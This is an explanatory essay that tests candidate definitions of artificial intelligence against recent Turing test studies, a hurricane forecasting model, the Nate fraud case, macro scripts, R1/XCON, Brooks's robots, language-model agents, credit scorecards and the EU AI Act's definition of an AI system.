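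Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, then ran the harder version that Turing described. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to choose which was human. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and they played 1,023 games that counted. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, so a machine indistinguishable from a person would score about 50.

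| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 without one | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

The persona consisted of instructions to behave like a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much. With it, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did the real people. A result near 50 per cent could also mean that interrogators were guessing at random, but they were paying enough attention to reject ELIZA in about three games out of four.

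Later tests have had mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed in Finnish, in an experiment that 36 people completed in May 2026. The judge saw answers from a person and a model side by side and chose after each question, which allowed much less follow-up than a five-minute conversation. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into group discussions where every participant both judged and was judged, and found that people still sometimes took models for humans. Speech is harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly identified about 84 per cent of the spoken conversations between a person and a machine.

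### What a machine has to hide

The instructions that worked best told the models to appear less able than they were. The best one in the 2023 study described someone who is "pretty bad at math" and types too quickly to spell well. In 2025, the experimenters also delayed each message to suggest typing, mostly by about 0.3 seconds per character, so a 25-character reply to a 40-character message took about ten seconds to appear. Turing had foreseen the need for this. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105,621, which is too low by 100.

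Interrogators seldom asked the kind of question Turing had in mind. In the 2025 study, 61 per cent of games included small talk and only 12 per cent included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine is and doesn't directly measure intelligence.

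This is a problem for anyone who makes passing the test the criterion for AI. GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent when a few lines of instructions told it to pose as a teenager and 36 per cent without them. If the pass mark is 50, it counts as AI only with those instructions. If the mark is 30, as Turing's prediction implies, GPT-4.5 passes either way, but GPT-4o fails along with ELIZA. Jones and Bergen answer a related objection, that the people who wrote the instructions deserve the credit, by noting that developers could train a model to behave this way permanently. That would settle GPT-4.5's score, but it wouldn't help with GPT-4o, which almost everyone counts as AI and which interrogators identified about as easily as a program from the 1960s.

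A defender of the imitation criterion could require only that a system be *able* to imitate a person when given suitable instructions. GPT-4.5 without its persona would then qualify, and perhaps GPT-4o, but systems that don't converse still wouldn't.

### A hurricane model and an app with people inside

Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicts a storm's path and strength. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry found that up to 6 September the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 per cent five days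 ahead.

Forecasters, journalists and the company that made it all call this model AI. It doesn't chat, show emotion or pretend to be anyone, and it can't be instructed to act like a shy teenager. It doesn't imitate human forecasters either, since it is valuable because its forecasts differ from theirs and are more accurate. A criterion that requires imitating people is therefore too narrow. Jones and Bergen repeat an old comparison with aircraft, which engineers test by how well they fly, not by how closely they resemble birds.

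People can also pose as software. Albert Saniger founded Nate, a company whose shopping app promised to complete a purchase on any retail website after a single tap. The app was supposed to use AI to choose the size, enter the payment details and confirm the order. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office press release, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the true rate of automation was "effectively zero percent", and hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines made the purchases by hand.

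Prosecutors say that Saniger raised more than $40 million partly through these claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission has brought a parallel civil case and gives the sum as over $42 million in *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). Both sets of charges are allegations. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's note from June 2026, says that Saniger had pleaded not guilty and was free on a $250,000 bond, with a conference in the criminal case set for 5 November 2026. It calls this the first case over claims about AI to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

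If the allegations are true, people provided the service, so it behaved exactly as a person would. A customer who tapped "buy" and received the right shoes had no way of knowing whether a program or a person had filled in the form. Defenders of the imitation criterion can fairly reply that it applies only to machines, but then behaviour alone can't show whether something is AI, since someone must also check what produced the behaviour.

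The case also raises the question of which machines count as AI. Prosecutors allege that in 2021 Saniger had engineers write bots to handle some of the orders, after telling investors that Nate didn't use "dumb bots". Replacing every contractor with a bot would have made the service fully automatic, but it still would not have been what he had promised, because his investors had paid for a particular kind of software rather than ordinary scripts that filled in forms.

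### The pocket calculator

To include the hurricane model, the definition can drop the requirement that AI resemble people and instead cover software that does tasks for which people need intelligence. This is close to the wording attached to the Dartmouth proposal. Predicting a hurricane's path takes a person years of training, so the model qualifies. Chatbots also qualify, whether or not they pretend to be human.

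Like that wording, though, this version lets in the pocket calculator, which does work that observatories and armies once employed people to do all day. Inside, it follows a short fixed procedure. To multiply 13 by 11, for example, a simple binary calculator can write 11 as 8 + 2 + 1 and add up copies of 13, each doubled the right number of times:

$$13 \times 11 = (13 \times 8) + (13 \times 2) + (13 \times 1) = 104 + 26 + 13 = 143$$

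Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, so the circuit only has to shift and add. Hardly anyone calls such a circuit artificial intelligence, so the repaired criterion is too broad.

Defenders can exclude the calculator by saying that arithmetic never required intelligence, since a calculator can do it. But then the list of tasks that require intelligence would shrink each time a machine mastered one (the AI effect). They can instead require a machine to do many different tasks, but that would also exclude the hurricane model, which only forecasts storms.

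A more promising definition covers only tasks for which nobody can write down a complete procedure, such as recognising a face or holding a conversation, and so excludes arithmetic. Weather forecasting doesn't fit this division. Long before DeepMind's model, meteorologists were predicting hurricanes with programs that solve equations people had written down for the movement of air, heat and water. The National Hurricane Center used such programs for decades before it began using AI models in June 2025. People don't usually call the older programs AI, even though they forecast the same storms for the same forecasters.

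## Macro tools: detecting a trigger and responding as the criterion

It is much easier to agree on whether a program detects something and responds than on whether it resembles a person. Macro tools, which let people automate clicks and keystrokes, make the first criterion easy to test because a complete macro may be only a few lines long.

Many macros are *event–condition–action* programs. An event makes the program check a condition, and if the condition holds, the program performs an action. For example, an email rule might run whenever a message arrives (the event), check whether it came from the bank (the condition) and, if so, move it to a folder (the action). A condition–action rule has no separate event, so a program that uses one has to keep checking the condition.

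### A script that waits for green

AutoHotkey is a free macro language for Windows with a command that looks up the colour of a single pixel. It represents each colour as three two-digit numbers in base 16, for red, green and blue, where 00 means none and FF (255) means full strength. AutoHotkey's documentation gives purple as 0x800080, which is half-strength red and blue with no green. Pure green is 0x00FF00.

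Suppose an office program takes several minutes to prepare a report. A small square on the screen stays red during this time and turns green when the report is ready, and the user must then click a Save button. This script does the waiting:

```
Loop
{
    colour := PixelGetColor(400, 300)
    if (colour = 0x00FF00)
    {
        Click 400, 360
        break
    }
    Sleep 200
}
```

`Loop` repeats everything between the outer brackets. The next instruction reads the colour of the pixel 400 places across and 300 down, inside the square, and stores it. The `if` line compares the stored colour with pure green. If they match, the script clicks 60 pixels lower, where the Save button is, and `break` ends the loop. If they don't, the script waits 200 milliseconds and starts again. If the report takes four minutes, the script checks the pixel about 1,200 times before it clicks.

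The script responds only to the colour. If the next version of the office program uses a slightly different green, the script will wait for ever. If a holiday photograph covers the square and has a pure green pixel in the right place, the script will click whatever is 60 pixels below.

People share macros like this one. *Pixel Click*, on the AutoIt Wiki, is written in a similar language. It searches for a pixel of a given colour, clicks on it and repeats until the user presses a key to stop it. It also checks whether the user has swapped the mouse buttons.

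The green-button script detects a change, chooses between clicking and waiting, and acts, so it meets the criterion as well as a thermostat does. But people ordinarily call such scripts automation. Google makes a similar distinction in Workspace Studio, an "if this, then that" service for office workers. Its users build *flows* without writing code. Each flow starts with an event or a schedule, then runs steps in an order the user sets, such as "send an email" or "ask Gemini" (Google's language model). Google says that flows "can optionally use AI". If detecting a trigger and responding were enough for AI, every flow would use AI and it wouldn't be optional. Google's narrower use of the label is stronger evidence because the company sells AI and has good commercial reasons to apply the label widely.

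If the script counted as AI, almost every program would too, just as almost every program is an agent by Russell and Norvig's definition.

### Replacing one line with a classifier

Now suppose that the status square changes its shade and position with every update. A programmer collects 2,000 screenshots, labels each one "ready" or "not ready", and uses them to train an image classifier, a program that takes a picture and returns a probability. If $s$ is the current screenshot and $p(s)$ is the probability that the report is ready, the condition changes from "the pixel is green" to

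$$p(s) > 0.9$$

The loop, the click and the pause stay the same. Most people would call the classifier AI, since it comes from machine learning, but they might disagree about whether the whole script is now AI.

One answer is that a script with an AI part is AI. This matches how people talk about products, but it applies very widely. Machine Learning Mastery demonstrates a customer service program in which a stand-in for a language model labels one message "billing" and another "general". Both messages then go through the same four functions in the same order, because nothing depends on the label. If the program used a real model, this answer would count it as AI, even if nobody ever looked at the labels. A more careful version would require the learned part to affect what the program does. The new green-button script qualifies under this version, because its classifier determines when the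 script clicks.

The other answer is that the classifier is AI and the rest is still automation. But the classifier only turns a picture into a number, and ordinary code clicks in response to that number. People who give this answer have stopped using detection and response as their criterion and are using learning instead. They should also say that in the "AI agents" companies now build from large language models, the model is AI but the program that carries out its instructions is not. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, published in December 2024, describes these agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, and the loop is ordinary code.

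### Reflex agents

Russell and Norvig's simple reflex agent, which reacts only to its current input, seems to be a counterexample to the claim that trigger-based code is never AI. People who think the original script obviously isn't AI sometimes make this claim, arguing that such code is "just if statements". The EU's AI Act takes a related position on rules written solely by people.

Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. If its square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise it moves to the other square. Starting in A with both squares dirty, it finishes cleaning in three steps. It then moves back and forth forever, because it has no memory of the other square and no rule for stopping. The original green-button script is a reflex agent with a single rule.

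This is weak evidence that reflex agents are AI. Russell and Norvig say such agents have limited intelligence and treat them only as a starting point. A biology textbook can likewise discuss viruses without claiming they are alive. Systems that people built and used as AI are a better test.

### R1 and its rules

The best-known such system is R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most orders were different and many lacked something essential. A typical order had about 90 components. According to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, DEC had already failed three times to automate turning an order into a complete design.

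*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a program with three stores of information. A database described the 420 components that DEC supported. A *working memory* held the customer's order, the design so far and the name of the current subtask. A rule memory held 772 condition–action rules, 480 of them about configuring computers.

A separate program, the interpreter, applied the rules in a cycle. It compared the rules with the working memory, found those whose conditions all held, and carried out the action of one of them, which programmers call *firing* the rule. The action changed the working memory, so different rules could match on the next cycle.

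One of McDermott's rules shows how this worked. It concerned a multiplexer, a module for connecting several terminals, and applied when R1 was fitting modules into slots. Among other conditions, R1 had to have chosen this multiplexer as the next module to fit, enough suitable slots had to be free, and R1 could not yet have reserved any panel space for it. The rule's action only changed the current subtask to checking for panel space, so on the next cycle the rules for fitting modules no longer matched and the rules for checking panel space could fire.

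Several rules often matched at once. McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* that when one matching rule used all the information another did and more, the interpreter chose the more specific rule. Suppose the green-button script worked this way and had two rules, "if the square is green, click Save" and "if the square is green and the disk is full, show a warning". If the square were green and the disk full, both rules would match and the interpreter would show the warning.

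R1 needed almost no search, although McDermott had expected it to need some rules to propose the next part of a design and others to reject bad proposals. Except when working out the sequence of certain modules, R1 had enough information at each step to recognise an acceptable next move, so it seldom had to go back and try something else. It therefore worked mostly by detecting a situation and responding to it.

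DEC tested R1 on 50 recent orders in October and November 1979. R1 fired an average of 1,056 rules per order, and six experts who checked the results found 12 mistakes. McDermott says that all but two of these concerned details finer than human configurers normally worked out. The experts returned the orders in groups of ten, and the team corrected the errors between groups, so the 12 mistakes don't give an error rate for any one version. Even so, the result convinced DEC to start using R1.

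Bobrow and colleagues report that by 1986 XCON had about 3,500 rules and configured more than 97 per cent of orders for DEC's VAX-11 computers. The University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System* gives a total of 10,129 rules in September 1988 and repeats DEC's estimate that XCON saved around $40 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives the saving as $25 million. Such savings estimates depend on guessing how many orders would have gone wrong without the program.

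People at the time described R1 as AI. In *R1 And Beyond*, DEC's Stephen Polit recalls that R1's success made AI a more legitimate industrial interest within the company and gave DEC the image of a leading practitioner. Anyone who says that trigger-based code is never AI must therefore say that one of the most famous commercial AI systems of the 1980s was not AI. That position is consistent, but it proposes a new use of the term instead of describing how people have used it.

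### Rodney Brooks's layered robots

R1 dealt with typed orders, but researchers also built robots from triggers and responses. According to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), the dominant view in AI in the mid-1980s was that a mobile robot needed three separate systems, for sensing, planning and carrying out the plan. Rodney Brooks, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the work differently.

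Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, proposed building a robot's control system from layers that each connect sensors to motors and produce a complete behaviour. The lowest layer avoids obstacles, the next wanders, and a third heads for distant places that look reachable. A higher layer can briefly replace signals in a lower one, but if the higher layer produces nothing, the lower one carries on. The layers consist of small state machines with timers. According to Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, his group later wrote sets of rules that a compiler turned into these machines.

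Rodney Brooks's first robot, Allen, would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurry away. Allen's program treated each sonar echo as a push that weakened with the square of the distance. A wall one metre to the left therefore pushed four times as hard as a person two metres to the right, and if the combined push was large enough, Allen moved right. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, each had only four sensors with yes-or-no outputs. Their three-layer program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer chased moving objects and another stopped the car before it hit anything, so the cars followed things at a short distance although no rule specified this behaviour.

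Herbert, a robot with an arm, took empty drink cans from people's desks. Its behaviour modules did not send messages to one another. A vision module steered Herbert until a can was in front of it. When the arm modules detected that the wheels had stopped, they began to search. The hand closed when something interrupted a beam between its fingers, and the arm then pulled back. The same thing happened if a person put a can into the hand.

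Brooks says that behaviour like this only seems goal-directed, and that it emerges from simpler behaviours that are not. But he also presents the robots as an alternative route to artificial intelligence, and rejects the complaint that they can't do more impressive tasks. He argues that nobody objects that a medical expert system can't climb mountains, and that it is equally unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess.

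This is a good reply to people who dismiss the robots for what they can't do, but it gives no positive reason for counting them as AI, since the green-button script can't play chess either. One of the robots, Toto, was also more than a pure reflex agent, because it recorded landmarks as it moved and used them to find its way back. Tom and Jerry are closer to the macro, and anyone who counts them as AI needs to explain why a few rules are enough in a toy car but not on a computer screen.

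### Number of rules, chaining and inference engines

The number of rules is the most obvious difference between R1 and the script, but it doesn't give a clear threshold for AI. McDermott's prototype could already configure simple orders with only about 250 rules, so it is hard to say when R1 would have become AI as the total rose to more than 10,000. Software Memories' *AI memories* describes a wine-recommending demonstration with about 40 rules, used by Teknowledge, which sold expert systems. A payroll program that covers every tax allowance could easily have more rules than that, and people don't usually call payroll software AI.

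A second proposal is that in AI the rules must *chain*, meaning that one rule's action makes another rule's condition true. R1's rules did this about a thousand times per order, while the script's only rule fires once. But adding a link is easy. If a second script closes the window when the word "Saved" appears, the first script's click will trigger it. Herbert's modules chained in much the same way, through changes in the outside world. In a large spreadsheet, one new number can make thousands of formulas recalculate in turn, but this doesn't make the spreadsheet AI.

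A more substantial difference is that R1 kept its rules separate from the interpreter that applied them, called an *inference engine*. Someone who adds a rule to the green-button script must decide where in the loop it goes. McDermott could add a rule to R1 without specifying when to try it, because the interpreter considered all the rules on every cycle. When experts found a mistake, he changed the rule responsible or split it in two.

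Bobrow and colleagues use a payroll program to show what this separation achieves. A conventional payroll program contains knowledge about tax, but its programmers have built in only one use for it. If they stored the same knowledge explicitly, the program could also answer questions such as how two more deductions would change someone's tax. Bobrow and colleagues call this version "the AI payroll system", though they accept that the boundary is imprecise, because programs can represent knowledge explicitly to different degrees.

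This kind of flexibility is useful, but making it a criterion for AI would exclude Tom and Jerry, whose rules Brooks's group had compiled by hand into logic gates. A separate engine isn't enough to make a program AI, because an ordinary email program has one. It applies the user's list of rules to each new message, and nobody thinks moving the bank's emails to a folder is AI.

R1 may seem different mainly because it did work that had required experts and that three earlier programs had failed to do. That is a reasonable explanation of why people were impressed. But as a definition, it would again count any program that does a task for which people need intelligence, including a pocket calculator.

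### Workflows and language-model agents

Companies still use trigger-based programs for office work, now often with AI inside them. The documentation for UiPath's screen automation software describes tools for finding and clicking images, monitoring events and analysing colours, and a computer vision server. A customer can therefore build a program much like the green-button script, with or without a trained model.

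Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, distinguished two kinds of such systems in its December 2024 guide. In a *workflow*, language models and tools follow "predefined code paths". In an *agent*, the model directs its own process and chooses which tools to use. Suppose a customer writes to complain about a missing refund. In a workflow, a model might label the message "refund", and code would then run the steps a programmer set out for refunds. An agent might look up the order, find that the customer returned the parcel, and check with the courier before choosing what to do. A message triggers a response in both cases, but the systems differ in how they arrive at the steps in between.

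In *Building effective agents*, the programmer Simon Willison welcomed Anthropic's definition because most people who talk about agents seem to assume that everyone shares their meaning. Google's product is an example of this problem. One of its templates collects a user's unread emails on a schedule, has Gemini summarise them and posts the summary in a chat. Under Anthropic's definition, this is a workflow because Gemini writes the text but doesn't choose the steps. When Google launched the service in December 2025, 9to5Google (2025) quoted its aim of putting "custom agent creation in the hands of every employee". Google's tutorial calls the email summary a flow, while its product page uses both "flows" and "AI agents".

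By 2026, software companies were drawing the line between individual steps as well as between whole systems. Microsoft's guide for developers describes a spectrum from programs in which the model decides everything to programs in which code does, with no AI reasoning at the code end. It tells developers to ask "who should decide what happens next?" Microsoft also lets developers wrap a workflow so that it looks like an agent from outside, so users may not be able to tell which they are using. IBM recommends agents when no rule gives the correct next step. It warns against using them to enforce business rules, because they "approximate" and don't always follow instructions exactly.

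Salesforce's Agentforce, a system for building customer service agents, is a borderline case. In an earlier version, the language model made every decision, and the same request could lead to different actions. Since February 2026, developers have been able to combine if–else rules, which run as ordinary code, with written instructions for a model. Salesforce's example is a bank transfer.

Suppose a customer asks to move $8,000 and the limit is $5,000. The code finds both account numbers and a valid amount, but the amount is over the limit, so it sets a variable called `validation_passed` to false. While that variable is false, the system removes the transfer from the list of actions the model can take. The model explains the problem and offers to send the maximum, split the payment or put the customer in touch with support. The customer types "fine, just do the five". The model interprets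 this as $5,000, the code checks the new amount and sets the variable to true, and the transfer becomes available.

| Step | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Recognising that the customer wants a transfer | Usually the model, though clear requests can bypass it |
| Checking the account details and the limit | Code |
| Explaining the options and interpreting the reply | The model |
| Making the transfer available | Code |
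| Choosing to carry it out | The model |

Salesforce calls the whole system an agent. By Anthropic's definition, it is partly a workflow, because a developer fixed the checks and their order, and partly an agent, because the model chooses when to use the transfer once it is available. The two answers about the image classifier also apply here. If one influential AI part makes the whole system AI, that includes any customer exchange that the if–else rules handle without calling the model. Someone who counts only the learned part will say that the bank has put an AI model in front of an ordinary program.

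The ordinary program is very important to the bank because it can catch some of the model's mistakes. If the model mistakes "fifteen hundred" for 15,000, the limit check will block the transfer, using a comparison much like the one in the green-button script. But if the model mistakes it for 500, the code will let the transfer through because the amount is under the limit.

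## The credit scorecard: learning from data as the criterion

A bank's transfer limit is a number that somebody chose. Banks also use numbers that a program has worked out from old records, especially when deciding whom to lend to. Many people say that a program is AI if it learned what to do from data, and ordinary software if people wrote its rules. This criterion explains why a trained image classifier seems to be AI and a test for a green pixel doesn't.

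A credit scorecard is a table that gives an applicant points for each of several facts, which the lender then adds up. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, use this small example:

| Fact about the applicant | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Not given | 2 |
| | Up to 3,000 | −4 |
| | 3,000 to 5,000 | −3 |
| | 5,000 to 7,000 | 0 |
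| | 7,000 to 10,000 | 3 |
| | Over 10,000 | 5 |
| Payments made 30 to 59 days late | None | 8 |
| | One | −13 |
| | Two or more | −29 |

Someone who earns 4,000 a month and has paid late once gets −3 for income and −13 for the late payment, a total of −16. With no late payment, the same person would get −3 and +8, a total of +5. A complete scorecard has more rows, such as one for how much of their credit limit a person is using.

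Poretschkin and Naeven scale the score so that every additional 20 points doubles the odds that the applicant will repay. The late payment lowers the score by 21 points, so it divides the odds by $2^{21/20}$, or about 2.1.

### Where the points come from

The points come from a public set of records on 150,000 borrowers, which show whether each person later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. Poretschkin and Naeven used 105,000 of the records to build their scorecards and kept the rest for testing.

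They first divided each fact into ranges, called *bins*, and measured how well each bin separates people who repaid from people who defaulted. For a bin $B$, let $p_0$ be the share of all the repayers who fall in it and $p_1$ the share of all the defaulters. The bin's *weight of evidence* is

$$\text{WoE}(B) = \ln p_0 - \ln p_1$$

In one of their trial tables, the bin for incomes from 2,692 to 4,000 contains 13.3 per cent of the repayers and 18.6 per cent of the defaulters. Its weight of evidence is $\ln(0.133/0.186) \approx -0.34$, and the minus sign means people in this bin are riskier than average.

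The next step is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It assumes that

$$\ln(\text{odds of repaying}) = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$$

where each $x$ is the weight of evidence of the applicant's bin for one fact. People fix the form of this equation in advance. The program then searches for the values of $b$ and the $w$s that make the outcomes in the records as probable as possible. Finally, it converts each term into points:

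$$\text{points} = \frac{20}{\ln 2} \times w \times x \approx 28.9\,wx$$

For one late payment, $x$ is −0.882 and $w$, inferred from the published points, is about 0.53. The product of $x$, $w$ and 28.9 is roughly −13.5, close to the −13 in the table.

The weight of 0.53 would be hard to work out by hand. In the raw records, people with no late payments had about four times the odds of repaying that people with one had. The scorecard counts this as a factor of only about two, because people who pay a month late often have other problems, such as longer delays, for which it deducts points separately. The regression has to use all the facts together to avoid counting the same problem twice.

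Even so, an experienced credit manager could have written the same table from judgement. The software that looks up the points and adds them would be identical. No one could tell from the finished program where the table came from, as with the stored plans imagined for the soldiers in F.E.A.R.

Anyone who makes learning the criterion for AI must therefore look at a system's history as well as its code. That isn't unreasonable, since whether a signature is genuine also depends on who wrote it. But it means two lenders could treat every applicant identically while only one of them was using AI.

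### The seven elements of the EU definition

Whether a scorecard is AI matters legally in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies only to software that meets its definition of an *AI system* in Article 3(1). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements. The table applies them to software that adds up a scorecard's points.

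| Element | What it requires | Scorecard software |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Running on machines | Meets it, though the same table on paper would not |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human involvement | Meets it, even if a clerk types in the facts |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, because "may" makes this optional | Need not meet it, and its points stay fixed |
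| "explicit or implicit objectives" | A goal that developers state or that we can deduce | Meets it by separating likely repayers from likely defaulters |
| "infers … how to generate outputs" | The capability to infer | Disputed |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | An output of one of these kinds | Meets it, since a score is a prediction |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | An effect on the surroundings | Meets it, since the score affects who gets a loan |

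A digital thermostat meets every element of the definition except inference about as well as the scorecard does. Poretschkin and Naeven agree with the legal scholar Philipp Hacker that inference is the decisive feature, because conventional software can meet the other elements.

The Act explains inference in *Recital 12*, part of its preamble. The capability to infer covers both obtaining outputs and deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". It goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". The recital excludes systems that automatically carry out operations based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" (human beings). It also names two families of techniques that make inference possible, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", so a system can count as AI under EU law without learning.

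According to the guidelines, a system doesn't need to show every element during both development and use. A scorecard that only adds numbers when in use could still qualify, because a program derived its points from data beforehand. The credit manager's identical table would not qualify, because a person defined all of its rules, so two systems that behave identically can differ in legal status under the Act.

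### From a list of techniques to a capability

The first draft of the Act instead defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I and could generate outputs for objectives set by humans. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a working paper from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reproduces the Commission's original wording. *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021), a Minimize Regret blog post that welcomed the proposal, quotes the list, which had three groups: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

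The draft's list of techniques was easy to apply, because lenders know which techniques they used. It plainly covered logistic regression, but it also covered a great deal of ordinary software, which Christofides complained about in *The EU wants to regulate statistics*. A list also goes out of date, so the draft gave the Commission the power to revise it.

The Council narrowed the definition in 2022. Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers* reports that several member states had found the previous version "too broad and ambiguous" to separate AI systems from some conventional software. The new text focused on machine learning and knowledge-based approaches. It replaced the Commission's power to update the definition with recitals explaining those terms. Poretschkin and Naeven note that the recitals listed logistic regression as a machine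 learning technique. WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) records that the Council's text included the word "infers" by December 2022.

The European Parliament's version, which Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act* describes as much broader, had no list of techniques and didn't require inference. It would have covered any machine-based system with some autonomy that generated outputs such as predictions or decisions. The final wording closely follows a revised definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. DailyAI quotes that definition, which includes the phrase "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

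The Council's text mentioned logistic regression, but the final text doesn't. That is only weak evidence that legislators wanted to exclude it, since they also dropped the names of nearly all other specific methods, including deep learning.

### The Commission on regression and averages

The Commission published its guidelines in February 2025 and adopted them on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

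Paragraph 42, which matters most to lenders, excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission reasons that these models can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". It adds that one sign of this could be that a system "has been used in consolidated manner for many years".

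The paragraph is hard to interpret. Read literally, it excludes software that speeds up methods such as regression. But the next sentence refers to "those models", which suggests that the Commission had regression models themselves in mind. Poretschkin and Naeven point out two further problems. Recital 12 says that the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, so a model that has this capacity can hardly be doing only basic data processing. Fitting a regression is also a kind of optimisation, but so is fitting any other machine learning model.

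The Commission's examples in this part of the guidelines are easier to follow. In one, a machine learning model approximates the behaviour of clouds or turbulence so that a physics-based weather simulation runs faster. In another, a model predicts network traffic to help a satellite allocate its bandwidth. Both models learn from data, but the Commission excludes both from its definition of AI, so it doesn't treat learning as enough to make a system AI.

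Paragraphs 46 and 47 exclude basic data processing, which involves no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples include a database query for customers who bought a certain product last month and a dashboard that charts average sales by region without recommending how to improve them. Paragraph 48 excludes certain chess programs. Paragraphs 49 to 51 exclude systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning. One such system predicts that tomorrow's temperature will be last week's average, and another forecasts a share price from its historical average.

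A fitted scorecard isn't basic data processing in this sense, because its weights are learned. It doesn't closely resemble the simple predictors either. About 6.7 per cent of the borrowers used to build Poretschkin and Naeven's scorecards defaulted. A program that predicted the average would give every applicant that same risk, so it couldn't rank them. Given a random repayer and a random defaulter, the scorecards score the repayer better about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A lender who wants to show that a scorecard falls outside the Act must therefore rely mainly on paragraph 42.

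The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), argues that paragraph 42 doesn't help such a lender because the exclusion covers regression only when it is used for optimisation. The Council also cites paragraph 45, which contrasts improving a system's computational performance with adjusting its "decision making models". It says that using logistic regression to decide whether people are eligible for a service involves adjusting those models.

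The argument from paragraph 45 is not conclusive, because the paragraph is about automatic self-adjustment and a finished scorecard doesn't adjust itself. The Council argues more convincingly that the guidelines contradict recital 12. The recital lists "learning, reasoning or modelling", so any one of the three should be enough to take a system beyond basic data processing, and regression involves at least modelling.

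The Council also calls it "bizarre" to consider how long people have used a system. Lenders and their supervisors have had decades to discover how regression goes wrong. That is a reason to regulate it more lightly, but it has no bearing on whether regression infers. Considering age also fits badly with the examples of AI in the Commission's guidelines, which include early expert systems for medical diagnosis. If age counted against a technique, today's neural networks would eventually stop being AI without anyone changing them.

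### Credit scoring as a high-risk use

The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness and setting their credit scores as high-risk uses, except for detecting financial fraud (Annex III, point 5(b)). High-risk systems must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. But many scorecards rely on logistic regression, so excluding that method could leave much of the industry outside rules that seem to have been written for it. A law firm's commentary, Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), predicted that lenders and insurers would welcome the exclusion and said it could be "hugely impactful".

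There is no strict contradiction, because under the Act a system must count as AI before its use can be classed as high-risk. Credit scoring with neural networks would still be covered if regression were not. The list of high-risk uses shows only that legislators expected some credit scoring to involve AI.

Even so, they listed it because they were concerned about discrimination in access to services such as loans and housing, and that concern applies to regression too. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested several models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. With a logistic regression that used no sensitive attributes, people from a marginalised group got a favourable result only 0.67 times as often as others. A neural network was more accurate but less equal, with a ratio of 0.58. Adjusting the training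 data raised the ratio to 0.85 and slightly reduced accuracy.

These results are a good argument for regulating regression-based scoring, but a weaker one for calling it AI. A prejudiced credit manager could write a table by hand that discriminated just as much. If the aim is to prevent unfair lending, the law could regulate all scorecards, regardless of how the points were chosen.

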